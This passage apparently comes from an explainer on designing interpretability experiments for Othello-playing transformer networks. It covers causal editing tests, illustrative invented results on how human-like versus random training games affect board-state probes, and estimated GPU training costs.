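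A causal test must also avoid penalising networks trained on human games for learning human preferences. The usual editing test would do so, because it counts every legal move missing from the top predictions as an error. A better test considers only moves that are legal on just one of the two boards, original or edited, and measures how much of their total probability shifts to those legal on the edited board. Chawla and colleagues used a similar measure to see which of two rule sets a network was following.

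Finally, researchers should train every network at least three times from different random starting weights. For small datasets, each run should also use a different sample of games, because one sample of 112,000 games may happen to contain more useful ones than another.

### Reading an invented set of results

Suppose researchers trained networks on human-like and random games at two sizes, with three runs for each combination. These invented figures give the percentage of squares that a probe misreads in human positions:

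| Training games | 112,000 games | 20 million games |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Random | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At 112,000 games, the human-like games produce the better board by 2.0 points. At 20 million, the random games do so by 2.3 points. The effect of the source therefore depends on the number of games, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is

(4.0 − 1.7) − (10.0 − 12.0) = 4.3 points

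If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error of this figure is about 0.46 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. An interaction of 0.5 points would be too small to interpret without more runs.

These results would mean that the main problem at 112,000 games was too little data, since both networks did badly and the random games gave no advantage. Quantity would still not explain everything, because at 20 million games, human-like games leave more than twice as many errors as random ones. Human-like play would then limit the board representation only once the network had enough examples to learn from.

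Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at 20 million games random openings reduce the human-like network's error only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and 5% random targets reduce it to 3.6%, but fully random targets reduce it to 1.9%. Missing positions and missing moves would then explain little, and the shortcut account would explain most of the remaining gap. If random openings had reduced the error to 1.9% instead, missing positions would be the better explanation.

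Whether source and size interact can depend on whether errors are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose that, between the smaller size and the larger, the error fell from 10% to 5% with human-like games and from 4% to 2% with random ones. The difference between the sources would shrink from 6 percentage points to 3, but human-like games would leave 2.5 times as many errors at both sizes. In the table above, the better source changes between the two sizes, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

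### What the experiments would cost

Balogh and Jelasity took between 70 minutes and 37 hours to train each chess model on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. If the shortest run used the smallest dataset and the longest run used the largest, both processed about 190 million tokens per hour. At that speed, one pass through 20 million Othello games (1.2 billion tokens) would take a little over 6 hours.

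These experiments have 22 conditions: five sizes of random-game dataset, five sizes of human-like-game dataset, three mixtures, one set of random openings, three kinds of target and five engine temperatures. Training three networks for each condition would take 66 runs. If every run processed 60 million games, equivalent to three passes through the 20 million, the total would be about 1,250 hours, or 52 days, on one H100.

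That is probably an overestimate, because Balogh and Jelasity's network has more than three times as many parameters as Othello-GPT. Karvonen trained a chess network of Othello-GPT's shape in 72 hours on one RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. Based on his settings, that works out to about 850 million tokens per hour. At that rate, the 66 runs would take about 12 days on one card. Three passes may not be enough, though. Chawla and colleagues used 250 in *MetaOthello*, which would take about 80 times as long, but they say their networks had stopped improving well before the end. Generating the games and training the probes would add to the total.

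The two easiest experiments need neither an imitator nor an engine. One trains a model on 112,000 random games for 100 passes, and the other trains a model on the championship games with random legal moves as targets. Each would take less than four hours, even at the slower speed. Researchers could run both several times before deciding whether to generate millions of human-like games.
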